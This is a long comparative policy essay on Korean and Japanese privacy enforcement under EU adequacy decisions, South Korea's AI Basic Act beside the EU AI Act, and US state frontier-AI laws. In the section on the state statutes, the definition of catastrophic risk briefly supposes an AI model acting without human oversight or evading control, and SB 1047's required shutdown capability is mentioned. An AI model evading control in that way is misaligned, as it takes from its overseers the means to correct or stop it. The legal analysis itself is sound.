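In April 2025 SK Telecom, South Korea's biggest mobile operator, discovered that hackers had taken the SIM card data of about 23 million customers. The regulator found that the company had stored authentication keys without encryption, neglected basic access controls and told customers late. In August 2025 it fined the company 134.8 billion won (about $97 million), the largest fine up to that time. In January 2026 SK Telecom asked a court to annul the fine.

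Later cases vary widely in size. In February 2026 the regulator fined the Korean arms of Louis Vuitton, Dior and Tiffany a total of about 36 billion won over customer data leaks. In July it fined an Apple affiliate 252 million won, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission fined Apple KRW 252 million* (2026). Digital Today (2026) reported in January that the regulator had also penalised a public body, the National Research Foundation, over a leak from a system for submitting academic papers.

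The regulator also checks whether companies comply with its orders. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission confirmed KakaoTalk, Naver, Coupang, Baemin, and Karrot implemented* (2026) reports that, by the regulator's count for the second half of 2025, companies had carried out 211 of 222 corrective orders or submitted plans to do so. The count does not separate completed orders from planned ones, but few regulators in the region publish anything comparable.

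### What Korean victims obtained

SK Telecom's fine is payable to the state and amounts to about 5,800 won per affected customer. Korean law also lets victims claim compensation, in some respects on more generous terms than the GDPR. After a leak, a court can award up to five times the actual loss, up from three times before the 2023 amendment. A victim who cannot prove a loss can instead claim "statutory damages", a reasonable sum of up to 3 million won. The company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not at fault.

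Victims can also go to the regulator's Dispute Mediation Committee, which proposes a settlement that binds both sides if they accept it. The committee handled 126 cases in 2020 and resolved 89. In 77 of these, the parties agreed before the process ended. The committee's caseload is small compared with the 177,457 complaints and inquiries that the country's official privacy call centre received that year.

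Mediation works less well when a company has harmed millions of people. In November 2025 the committee proposed that SK Telecom pay 300,000 won to each of 3,998 applicants, about 1.2 billion won in all. The company refused. It could easily have afforded that sum, but paying all 23 million customers the same amount would have cost about 7 trillion won, more than fifty times the fine.

Groups of at least 50 victims can apply for collective mediation, and if the company rejects it, certain consumer and privacy organisations can bring a collective suit. That suit can stop the violation but cannot win damages, so victims who want money must bring their own claims. About 9,000 SK Telecom customers did so in May 2025, asking for 500,000 won each. Customers of three card companies that had a huge leak in 2014 won about 100,000 won each after years of litigation. SK Telecom's customers got some relief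 sooner, when the company halved their bills for one month.

### Japan's regulator and the rules for European data

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information dates from 2003. At first each ministry supervised the companies in its own sector. A 2015 amendment created a single regulator, which opened in January 2016 and took over from the ministries the following year. It is also called the Personal Information Protection Commission in English. The prime minister appoints its chair and eight other members for five years, with the consent of both houses of parliament, and can dismiss them only on grounds listed in the Act.

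Japan created the regulator before formal adequacy talks began in 2017, so the talks cannot have caused it to do so. But the EU's 1995 directive already made data transfers depend on adequacy, which gave Japan reason to expect that divided supervision would count against it.

The talks dealt largely with gaps in the text of Japan's law. In June 2018 the Japanese regulator adopted Supplementary Rules that bind companies receiving personal data from the EU. The rules widened the category of sensitive data and restricted transfers of European data from Japan to other countries. Japanese law gave people no right to see data that a company planned to delete within six months, and one of the rules created that right for data from the EU. If a booking company in Osaka kept guest records for four months, a guest whose details came from a travel agency in Munich could now demand a copy, but a guest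 from Kyoto could not.

In 2020 Japan's parliament removed the six-month exception from the Act, and the guest from Kyoto gained the same right. The European Commission welcomed this in its first review of the Japanese decision, *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023), as a sign that recognition had brought the two systems closer. Parliament also added to the Act most of a rule on what companies must tell people before asking them to consent to a transfer of their data abroad. South Korea has also written some of its supplementary rules into law. A concession made for foreigners can become general law, perhaps because a government finds it hard to explain why its own citizens should have fewer rights.

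### Japan's long wait for administrative fines

When the EU recognised Japan, the Japanese regulator could not fine anyone. It could recommend a change and then order it. A company that defied the order committed a crime, for which a court could fine it up to 300,000 yen, about €2,400 at the time. The European Parliament criticised these small fines in December 2018. The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2019) replied that the Commission did not share Parliament's concerns, but had added explanations to the decision and would monitor how well enforcement worked.

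The first review showed that the regulator rarely used coercion. Between April 2019 and September 2020 it offered guidance in 210 cases and mediated 45 disputes, but issued only five recommendations and two binding orders. No company received a fine for defying an order. The European Commission acknowledged that this might reflect a general Japanese preference for guidance and conciliation, but urged the regulator to use its binding powers more.

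Guidance can work. In 2021 Japan's regulator advised the messaging company Line to improve how it sent data abroad, after finding that a Chinese contractor had access to users' data. Line changed its privacy policy and named the destination countries, even though the regulator had found no specific violation. But Line was a famous company under intense public scrutiny, and an obscure data broker has less reason to follow such advice.

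Japan's 2020 reform made it compulsory to report serious leaks and raised the maximum fine to 100 million yen for companies that defy an order. A 2021 reform extended the regulator's supervision across the public sector and led it to add about 50 staff, for a total of around 200. The regulator can inspect public bodies and make recommendations to them, but it cannot fine them or give them binding orders.

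Parliament finally gave the regulator the power to impose its own financial penalty in July 2026. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) sets out five conditions for this surcharge. The company must have committed one of a listed set of violations, such as acquiring data improperly or passing it on unlawfully. It must have received money or something else of value for the violation or for stopping it, and must have failed to take reasonable care. The harm must be significant, and more than 1,000 people must be affected.

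The surcharge will correspond to what the company received. If a broker sells the records of 5,000 people for 10 million yen, it would owe about 10 million yen. With nothing to pay beyond that, a broker that expected to be caught only half the time would still see the sale as profitable, unless it feared criminal charges. Poor security is not a listed violation, and SK Telecom earned nothing from its leak, so a similar leak in Japan would probably bring no surcharge. The new power must take effect by 17 July 2028, more than nine years after the EU recognised Japan.

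### How conditional recognition works

An adequacy decision benefits Korean and Japanese companies that handle European data. Without one, a European company that sends customer files to Seoul normally needs approved contract terms and has to assess Korean law itself. The Korean and Japanese companies therefore have a reason to support a stronger regulator, even though it will supervise them too. Kahn-Freund argued that political power decides which parts of a foreign law survive. Recognition changes the politics by attaching a commercial reward to a stronger regulator, which ministries might prefer to leave out.

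EU recognition depends on a checklist that covers institutions as well as legal text. The European Commission assesses whether the rules, together with their supervision and enforcement, deliver the required protection, and does not require "a point-to-point replication of Union rules". Before the decision on Japan, the European Data Protection Board examined the draft, which the Commission revised twice during their discussions.

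The EU can also withdraw its recognition. In Japan's case, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/419* (European Commission, 2019) lists inadequate enforcement of the Supplementary Rules as one possible reason for doing so. A government that dismantled its regulator after winning recognition would therefore put its companies' data flows at risk. The threat of withdrawal is the part of the mechanism most likely to preserve an institution over time.

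The EU withheld recognition from South Korea until the country had an independent enforcer, but where the legal text was weak, it usually negotiated a repair. For example, the Korean Act allowed corrective orders only if inaction was likely to cause damage that would be hard to remedy. Under a binding supplementary rule, any violation of people's privacy rights counted as meeting this condition, and South Korea has since written this into the Act.

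Other gaps led the EU to narrow its decision. It excluded credit data held by banks and insurers because the Financial Services Commission, not the privacy regulator, supervised it. Britain judged the same arrangement differently. Regulations from its Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (2022) name the Financial Services Commission as one of South Korea's two independent supervisory authorities. The checklist evidently leaves room for judgement, which a government with a strong interest in trade may be tempted to use.

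The EU was most lenient about how much regulators used their powers. It accepted Japan's lack of administrative fines in 2019 and kept the recognition in place in 2023 after finding only two binding orders in eighteen months. By the time of the first review, the Japanese regulator had received no complaints about the Supplementary Rules, which were written specially for European data, and had opened no investigation into them on its own initiative. The European Commission encouraged random checks. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) made the same recommendation to South Korea, but otherwise praised the Korean regulator's active enforcement and kept the recognition.

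The threat of withdrawal is also weaker in practice than on paper. The Japanese decision required a first evaluation within two years, but the review meeting took place after 33 months and the findings appeared in April 2023, more than four years after the decision. South Korea's review ended in July 2026, although the EU had planned a three-year cycle. The European Commission does not appear to have repealed an adequacy decision on its own initiative. The Court of Justice has annulled two, both for the United States, after complaints by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, so litigation may be a greater risk to a foreign government than a scheduled review.

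### Domestic scandals, courts and campaigners

Both countries also had strong domestic reasons to protect personal data. In the Korean leak of 2014, a contractor's employee stole about 100 million records from the three card companies. South Korea's parliament responded with the rules on triple and statutory damages, which the EU had not asked for and the GDPR does not contain. The Constitutional Court had recognised the protection of personal data as a basic right in 2005, and in 2015 it ruled that people must have a way to change their resident registration numbers. Civil society groups had campaigned for years for an independent regulator.

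Enforcement powers nevertheless stayed divided for six years after the 2014 scandal, and parliament ended the division only after the EU talks had stalled twice. That sequence is the best evidence that EU recognition made a difference, but it is not conclusive, because the 2020 reform also let companies use pseudonymised data (data stripped of names and other direct identifiers) for statistics and research without consent. The government wanted this change for the data industry, and a stronger regulator made the package easier to defend. Many of the groups that had campaigned for the regulator opposed the looser rules.

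Domestic pressure better explains the size of recent Korean fines. In November 2025 the online retailer Coupang disclosed a leak from 33.7 million accounts. MLex's *South Korea regulator creates privacy-incident prevention unit, expands investigator ranks* (2025) reported a month later that the regulator would add six investigators and a seven-member division for preventive checks, because cases were becoming larger and more complex. In February 2026 the National Assembly raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations to 10% of revenue. The GDPR's maximum is 4%, so parliament did not need the increase to keep the EU's recognition.

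In Japan, a contractor's employee sold the details of millions of customers of the education company Benesse in 2014, and the following year parliament made it a crime to sell such databases for gain. Fines for companies were harder to pass. Keidanren, the main business federation, opposed them, and since the EU had already recognised Japan without them, supporters could not argue that the country's data flows depended on them. The fines eventually came as part of a domestic bargain. *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that the same bill loosened restrictions on using personal data to develop AI.

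India and Indonesia have also had leaks, court rulings and campaigners, but neither country got an independent regulator as a result. This supports the view that South Korea needed the offer of EU recognition to unify its enforcement. But South Korea is also richer, and its ministries had been enforcing privacy rules for years before the EU recognised it. The reform moved powers that officials were already using, which is much easier than building an enforcement body from nothing.

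## South Korea's AI Basic Act and the EU AI Act

South Korea strengthened its privacy regulator partly because the EU offered recognition in return, through what is called an adequacy decision. The EU AI Act contains nothing similar, and a Korean company that sells an AI system in Europe must follow the EU's rules whatever Korean law requires. Copying the EU's Act more closely would therefore save Korean exporters little. The nearest equivalent to an adequacy decision is an agreement that lets approved foreign laboratories check AI systems for the EU market, but this depends on the laboratories, not on the country's own AI law.

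The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* dates the country's first comprehensive AI bill to 2021, the year the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act. By November 2024 legislators had introduced 20 AI bills, which a subcommittee merged into one.

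The two laws resemble each other partly because both closely follow the definition of an AI system that the OECD adopted in 2023. The Korean version, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), covers systems that infer predictions, recommendations and decisions with varying autonomy and adaptability, and the EU's has the same elements. The tiers of risk and the duty to label AI-generated content are better evidence of European influence. CEPA concluded that South Korea had borrowed the EU's language on risk and transparency but not its heavy checks before launch.

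### The two laws compared

The table shows the main parts of both laws as of early December 2026. The South Korean entries combine the Act with its enforcement decree, the government regulation that fills in the details. They are based on *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a briefing by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim. Amendments to the Act and the decree took effect in July 2026, but they mainly promote the use of AI, especially in the public sector.

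| Part | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Banned uses, high-risk systems, systems that need only disclosure, and everything else; separate rules for general-purpose models | High-impact AI, generative AI, very large models, and everything else |
| Banned uses | Several, including social scoring | None |
| High-risk or high-impact systems | Detailed duties and an assessment before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A shorter list of duties and a self-review, since January 2026 |
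| Largest models | Extra duties above 10^25 computing operations | Extra duties from 10^26 operations, if the model meets two other conditions |
| Regulator | National authorities, and the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Largest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Remedies for affected people | Complaint to an authority, and an explanation of some decisions | Explanation as a general principle |

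The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI. A company may not build a face-recognition database by scraping photographs from the internet, or use AI to read employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person. The Korean Act has no bans. A lack of capacity cannot explain this, since a ban does not require a laboratory. Kahn-Freund's theory would explain why the Act does not limit the police. But most of the EU's bans also restrict companies, and the Korean Act names national competitiveness among its purposes.

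Both laws set heavier duties for AI that can seriously affect people. The EU classes AI as high-risk in two cases. The first is AI that controls the safety of products, such as lifts and medical devices, for which EU law already requires an outside check. The second is AI put to a listed use, such as recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams or border control. South Korea has only a list, which covers ten areas, including drinking water, medical devices, hiring, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren, and the government can add more by decree.

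A Korean company that provides high-impact AI must manage its risks, plan how to explain its results, protect users, have people supervise the system and keep records for five years. The EU adds requirements for the quality of training data, automatic logs, accuracy and cybersecurity, and companies must keep their documentation for ten years. They must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the legal requirements, before the system goes on sale. A Korean company only has to decide whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the ministry if it is unsure. It does not have to assess the system's impact on people's rights, but public bodies buying AI must give priority to products that have had such an assessment.

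The EU presumes that a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can add models trained with fewer operations. South Korea's threshold is 10^26 operations, the same order of magnitude as in the US state laws. To be covered, a model must also use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have broad and serious effects on fundamental rights. The developer of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would therefore have extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea. If a model meets the Korean criteria, its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling incidents, and send the results to the ministry. The EU's duties are broadly similar, and a code of practice gives the details.

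The Ministry of Science and ICT both enforces the Korean Act and promotes the AI industry. The Act has 17 articles in its chapter on developing AI and ten in its chapter on ethics and trust (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). The ministry's power to investigate companies was a late addition. Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry itself added the clause at a parliamentary subcommittee meeting. Neither the ministry nor the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is an independent regulator, but the EU Act requires national authorities to act independently and without bias.

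South Korea's stronger privacy regulator partly makes up for this weakness. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the regulator announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025 over possible breaches of privacy law. But privacy law does not cover AI dangers that involve no personal data, such as a faulty control system in a water plant.

Under the AI Basic Act, the ministry can fine a company directly for failing to tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, or for failing to appoint a required representative in South Korea. Most other breaches lead first to a corrective order, and the company risks a fine only if it disobeys the order. One test for whether a foreign company needs a representative is annual revenue of 1 trillion won, and the maximum fine is 0.003% of that amount.

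South Korean legislators have allowed much larger penalties in privacy law. The privacy regulator's fine on SK Telecom was about 4,500 times the maximum under the AI Basic Act. Legislators must therefore have chosen the low maximum, and a company that considers only the fine has little reason to comply if compliance is expensive.

### What a rejected borrower can do

Suppose a bank in Seoul builds its own AI system to score loan applications and turns down an applicant who gets a low score. Loans are on the Korean list, so the system looks like high-impact AI. But the Act's duties fall on those who provide AI. At a seminar on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, said a bank in this position could argue that it provides loans, uses the AI only internally and therefore does not have to tell the applicant that AI assessed her. According to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법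 적용 현장서 혼선*, Kang did not endorse this reading but wanted the law to rule it out, because people who don't know about the AI cannot challenge its assessment.

A bank in Lyon could not make this argument, because the AI Act treats a company that develops a system for its own use as its provider. Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank will have to tell a borrower that AI is involved in the decision, and she will be able to ask what part it played. She can also complain to a market surveillance authority, the type of body that deals with unsafe products. This right is much weaker than its counterpart in the GDPR. The authority has to take her complaint into account, but the AI Act, unlike the GDPR, does not let her go to court if she hears nothing for three months.

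One of the Korean Act's basic principles is that people should be able to learn the main criteria behind an AI result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. AJP, a Korean news agency, reports that industry groups consider the provision largely symbolic because they think only a handful of companies can interpret complex AI reasoning. The Act is more concrete about high-impact AI, for which companies must have a plan for providing explanations. But if the bank successfully argues that it provides no AI, it avoids that duty too.

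Older laws may help Jiwoo more. Since 2020, South Korea's credit information law has let people ask for an explanation of an automated credit assessment and object to it. The privacy law gives similar rights against fully automated decisions in general. These local substitutes cover much of her case, but they help less when a recruiter approves an AI-produced ranking of job applicants, because the decision is then no longer fully automated.

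At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, criticised the Act for not doing enough about redress and compensation. Jeong was especially concerned about AI agents, which can take many steps in a short time and leave it unclear whether the developer or the operator caused the damage. The Act does not settle how they should share responsibility. Jeong wanted companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident, and wanted the law to connect AI harm with existing rules on damages and insurance. But Jeong warned against adding rules without first assessing their costs.

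South Korea's AI Basic Act lacks a right to compensation, but the EU AI Act never contained one either, so the gap did not come from copying. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. New EU rules on defective products, which explicitly cover software, will apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They deal with injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, so they would not help a borrower wrongly refused a bank loan.

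### A first year without fines

The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year for fines and investigations, so penalties are unlikely before 22 January 2027. The Act's duties still apply during that time, but the ministry investigates only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. Because the grace period is ministry policy, the ministry can extend it without a vote in parliament.

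The Ministry of Science and ICT's stated aims were to limit confusion and give companies time to prepare. In October 2025 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that start-ups felt heavy pressure from possible investigations, Asia Business Daily reported. The ministry had already promised "minimum necessary regulation". Another, more practical reason was that companies had little time to study the final rules, because the ministry was collecting comments on the draft decree until 22 December 2025, a month before the Act took effect.

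People are still asking what the rules mean. The ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September 2026, according to 조 (2026), *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Of these, 212 were about transparency and 117 were about whether a system was high-impact. One difficulty with transparency was that the guidelines allow an invisible watermark but also require a written or spoken notice, which removes much of the reason to choose an invisible watermark.

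To decide whether an AI system is high-impact, a company checks whether it uses the system in a listed area, then assesses how serious the effects could be, considering the likely harm, how often it might happen and how much people really control the outcome. According to 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a lawyer's newspaper column, software that ranks job applicants could qualify even if a manager formally approves the list, while software that only corrects spelling in applications would not. But the government said in January 2026, AJP reported, that only self-driving vehicles at Level 4 or above, which need no human driver under set conditions, currently met the threshold. A company that relied on that statement could easily conclude that its hiring software was exempt.

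Kang raised further cases that the list leaves open, such as setting insurance premiums, automated investing and personnel decisions after hiring. Business groups want narrower rules. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reports that in October 2026 one federation asked for 19 changes and objected that the law regulated AI used only inside a company in the same way as services for customers. Kang, however, feared that some companies would read the law as not covering internal AI at all.

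The government aims to finish rewriting the guidelines on high-impact AI in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). If it misses the January date, the grace period could end before companies have the new criteria. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, wants the criteria in binding law instead of guidelines, which would make them easier to predict and harder for the ministry to change.

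Legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage models that could endanger national security or public safety. Another would add decisions on work assignments and staff management to the high-impact list. The government is more cautious. In November a presidential council adopted the principle that rules for companies should clarify existing standards before adding duties, except when current law cannot handle an urgent threat to life or basic rights (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

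In the first year, the ministry has built more capacity than it has used. It has staff to answer questions, a channel for companies that want a ruling, and guidelines, some of which it is already replacing. The queries suggest that at least some companies take the duties seriously without the threat of a fine, but they do not show whether a company that ignores the duties will face any consequence.

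### The institutions behind the European rules

The EU AI Act relies on a product safety system that the EU has been building since the 1980s. Suppose a company wants to sell software that looks for tumours in X-rays. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, which means little to an engineer, so European standards bodies are supposed to turn the requirement into technical specifications. If the company follows an officially recognised standard, the law presumes it meets the requirements the standard covers. A notified body, an organisation that a government has approved to test products, then checks the software and the company's procedures. Once the software passes, the company adds the CE mark, which also appears on European toys and kettles. If the software later proves dangerous, a market surveillance authority can order the company to withdraw it.

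A legislature could quickly copy the articles on all of this. But if the country had no competent testing bodies, companies could not get the certificates they needed, and the government would have to block sales, accept foreign certificates or ignore the rule. Copying the word "appropriate" without the standards would also leave each company to decide how accurate its software should be.

Companies assess themselves for most uses on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, including hiring and credit scoring. Outside checks are therefore less common than CEPA suggests when it writes that start-ups must pay auditors before they launch. Companies still need standards to know what a good assessment involves. A poorer country might find the standards harder to replace than the auditors, especially if its own experts have no part in writing them.

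South Korea could have required conformity assessments for at least some high-impact AI systems. It already tests and certifies electrical goods and medical devices, and the AI Basic Act supports voluntary certification, so a lack of testing and certification bodies is not a good explanation for its choices. Its legislators preferred to let products reach the market and correct problems afterwards.

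### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU did not have all the necessary institutions ready either. The Commission had asked the standards bodies to finish their work by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025, nine months before most high-risk duties were due to start, the Commission proposed a delay and other changes to the AI Act, in the same package as its revisions to the GDPR. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that one reason was to make sure companies had standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect.

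The AI part of the package moved faster than the part on the GDPR, which is still under negotiation. It became Regulation 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. High-risk uses on the list now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI in regulated products such as lifts has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Because these dates are fixed, the duties could still start before the standards are ready.

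Besides postponing duties, the final law extended relief for small companies to some larger ones. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it also gave companies a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. But the law expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine the providers of general-purpose models had taken effect on schedule in August.

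South Korea's duties for high-impact AI will therefore have been in force for almost two years before the EU's equivalent duties begin. Both governments faced a similar shortage of guidance, but South Korea started the duties and suspended the penalties, while the EU postponed the duties themselves. South Korea's approach makes companies classify their systems now and lets officials learn from their questions, but companies may get used to a law without penalties. The EU's approach avoids punishing companies for missing a standard that does not exist, but it leaves people without the protection until the duties begin.

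### How far the AI Act has spread

In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread both through companies' products and through foreign laws. Few close copies have followed. CEPA's survey found that Peru had two AI laws that echoed the European model but lacked strong oversight, and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. After industry secured weaker rules for some high-risk systems, Brazil's Senate approved the country's bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. Norway is adopting the AI Act itself, but because Norway belongs to the EU's single market, this is weak evidence of the law's appeal elsewhere.

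CEPA cites several explanations. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo argues that the Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a way that even European lawyers find difficult. The legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu point out that the EU moved before international bodies had agreed on common principles. The assessments are costly, and many governments expect more benefit than harm from AI. These explanations are plausible, but the lack of a reward like an adequacy decision may matter more.

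Japan chose a much lighter law. In May 2025, its parliament passed an act that promotes AI research and use and contains no penalties. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and offer advice, and companies have a duty to cooperate. Japan's privacy regulator worked similarly for years, relying more on guidance than on orders. Existing laws on privacy, copyright and crime still apply to AI.

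Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that is closer in structure to the EU AI Act than South Korea's is. The law, which has applied since 1 March 2026, prohibits certain uses, divides AI systems into high, medium and low risk, and requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems. Most systems already in use have a year to comply, and those in health, education and finance have 18 months. Vietnam has therefore copied more of the parts that depend on testing bodies and technical standards, although South Korea has more experience with both. The deadlines have not yet passed, so it is too early to say whether the assessments will be more than paperwork.

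It is also too early to say that the AI Act has failed to spread. Two and a half years after the EU adopted the GDPR, Brazil and California had passed related laws, but many countries had not yet followed. But the GDPR had an advantage, because the 1995 directive had already made European privacy rules familiar abroad. The AI Act has no such predecessor, and governments cannot yet see how its high-risk rules work in practice.

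Later borrowing may be narrower and better informed. Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor who heads the Korean association for AI law, expects the start of EU enforcement to have little immediate effect in South Korea. But he says in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026) that the government may consult the EU's detailed criteria when it revises the Korean provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI.

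## California's frontier AI law in New York and Illinois

Few countries have copied the EU AI Act closely, but New York and Illinois have copied California's frontier AI law almost clause by clause. The three states share a language, the common law and a federal constitution, and Democrats controlled all three when they passed these laws. Differences between the laws are therefore more likely to come from politics or administration than from legal culture. The comparison is still imperfect, because the later states could watch the earlier ones and largely the same companies had an interest in all three laws.

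### From SB 1047 to SB 315

In 2024 California's legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which went much further than the laws that followed. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists SB 1047's main requirements. Before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to undergo an independent audit every year. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $20 million and $60 million.

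*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress intervened over the bill, which was unusual. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. One of his objections was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Under their "trust but verify" approach, developers design their own safety practices but must disclose them, and officials get ways to check. In July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that Wiener was building the group's recommendations into a new bill, SB 53.

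Late amendments also weakened the new bill. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made assessments of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, presented it as a blueprint for other states.

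New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. This version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending law, New York State Senate *S. 8828*, replaced the whole original text with an article modelled on California's law. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

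Legislators in Asia usually weakened foreign privacy rules as they copied them, whereas New York weakened its own stronger AI rule by copying California's, which meant deleting the bar on dangerous releases. This is consistent with Kahn-Freund's view that politics shapes legal borrowing, since the deleted clause was the one that could have stopped a powerful company from selling its product, and removing it saved the state no money.

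The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), a bill from February 2026, followed California's law so closely that it included the plan for a public computing cluster, renamed from CalCompute to ILCompute. A competing bill, *SB3444* (2026), would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The legislature adopted neither approach and instead passed SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). SB 315 requires an annual independent audit, a part of SB 1047 that California and New York had left out.

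### The wording that stayed the same

All three statutes define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A frontier developer is considered "large" and has heavier duties if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

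New York's original bill instead measured size by spending on computing, with a threshold of $100 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that the switch to revenue narrowed the group of large developers. A company that spent $150 million training frontier models but earned only $300 million last year would have been large under the old test but is not under the new one.

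New York and Illinois also copied California's definition of catastrophic risk unchanged. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Each state requires large developers to publish and comply with a safety framework that covers the same ten topics, from risk thresholds to the security of model weights.

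New York changed one verb in that duty. California's frameworks describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York's must describe in detail how the developer "handles" it. Gluck thinks the change may have no practical effect, though "handles" could suggest that regulators expect more evidence of implementation. Neither verb sets a minimum level of safety. Because the states punish a developer for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep the framework's promises vague.

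Drafting errors are good evidence of copying because independent drafters rarely make the same one. New York's penalty for failing to register applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats the phrase. New York moved the duty to send the state summaries of internal-use risks into its reporting section, but its confidentiality clause for those summaries still cites the transparency section, whose California equivalent contains the duty. Illinois's confidentiality clause for employees' reports cites a section unrelated to employees.

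A court would probably disregard these errors. They fit Watson's account of drafters who work from a respected text, and they show that even lawyers who share a language and a legal tradition can lose the connections between clauses when they copy a law.

From 2027, officials in California, New York and Illinois will apply the same definition of a critical safety incident. This will also allow a rare test of Legrand's claim that words change meaning when they move between legal systems. If the states classify similar events differently, translation cannot be the reason, because all three laws are written in English.

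### What each state changed

The table compares the three statutes as enacted.

| Part | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General |
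| Power to make rules | Only to recognise federal standards for incident reports | General, including extra reporting duties | No general power in the act |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, with fees | Every year, with fees |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Whistleblowers | Protected, with a right to sue | No provision | Protected, but with no right to sue under the act |
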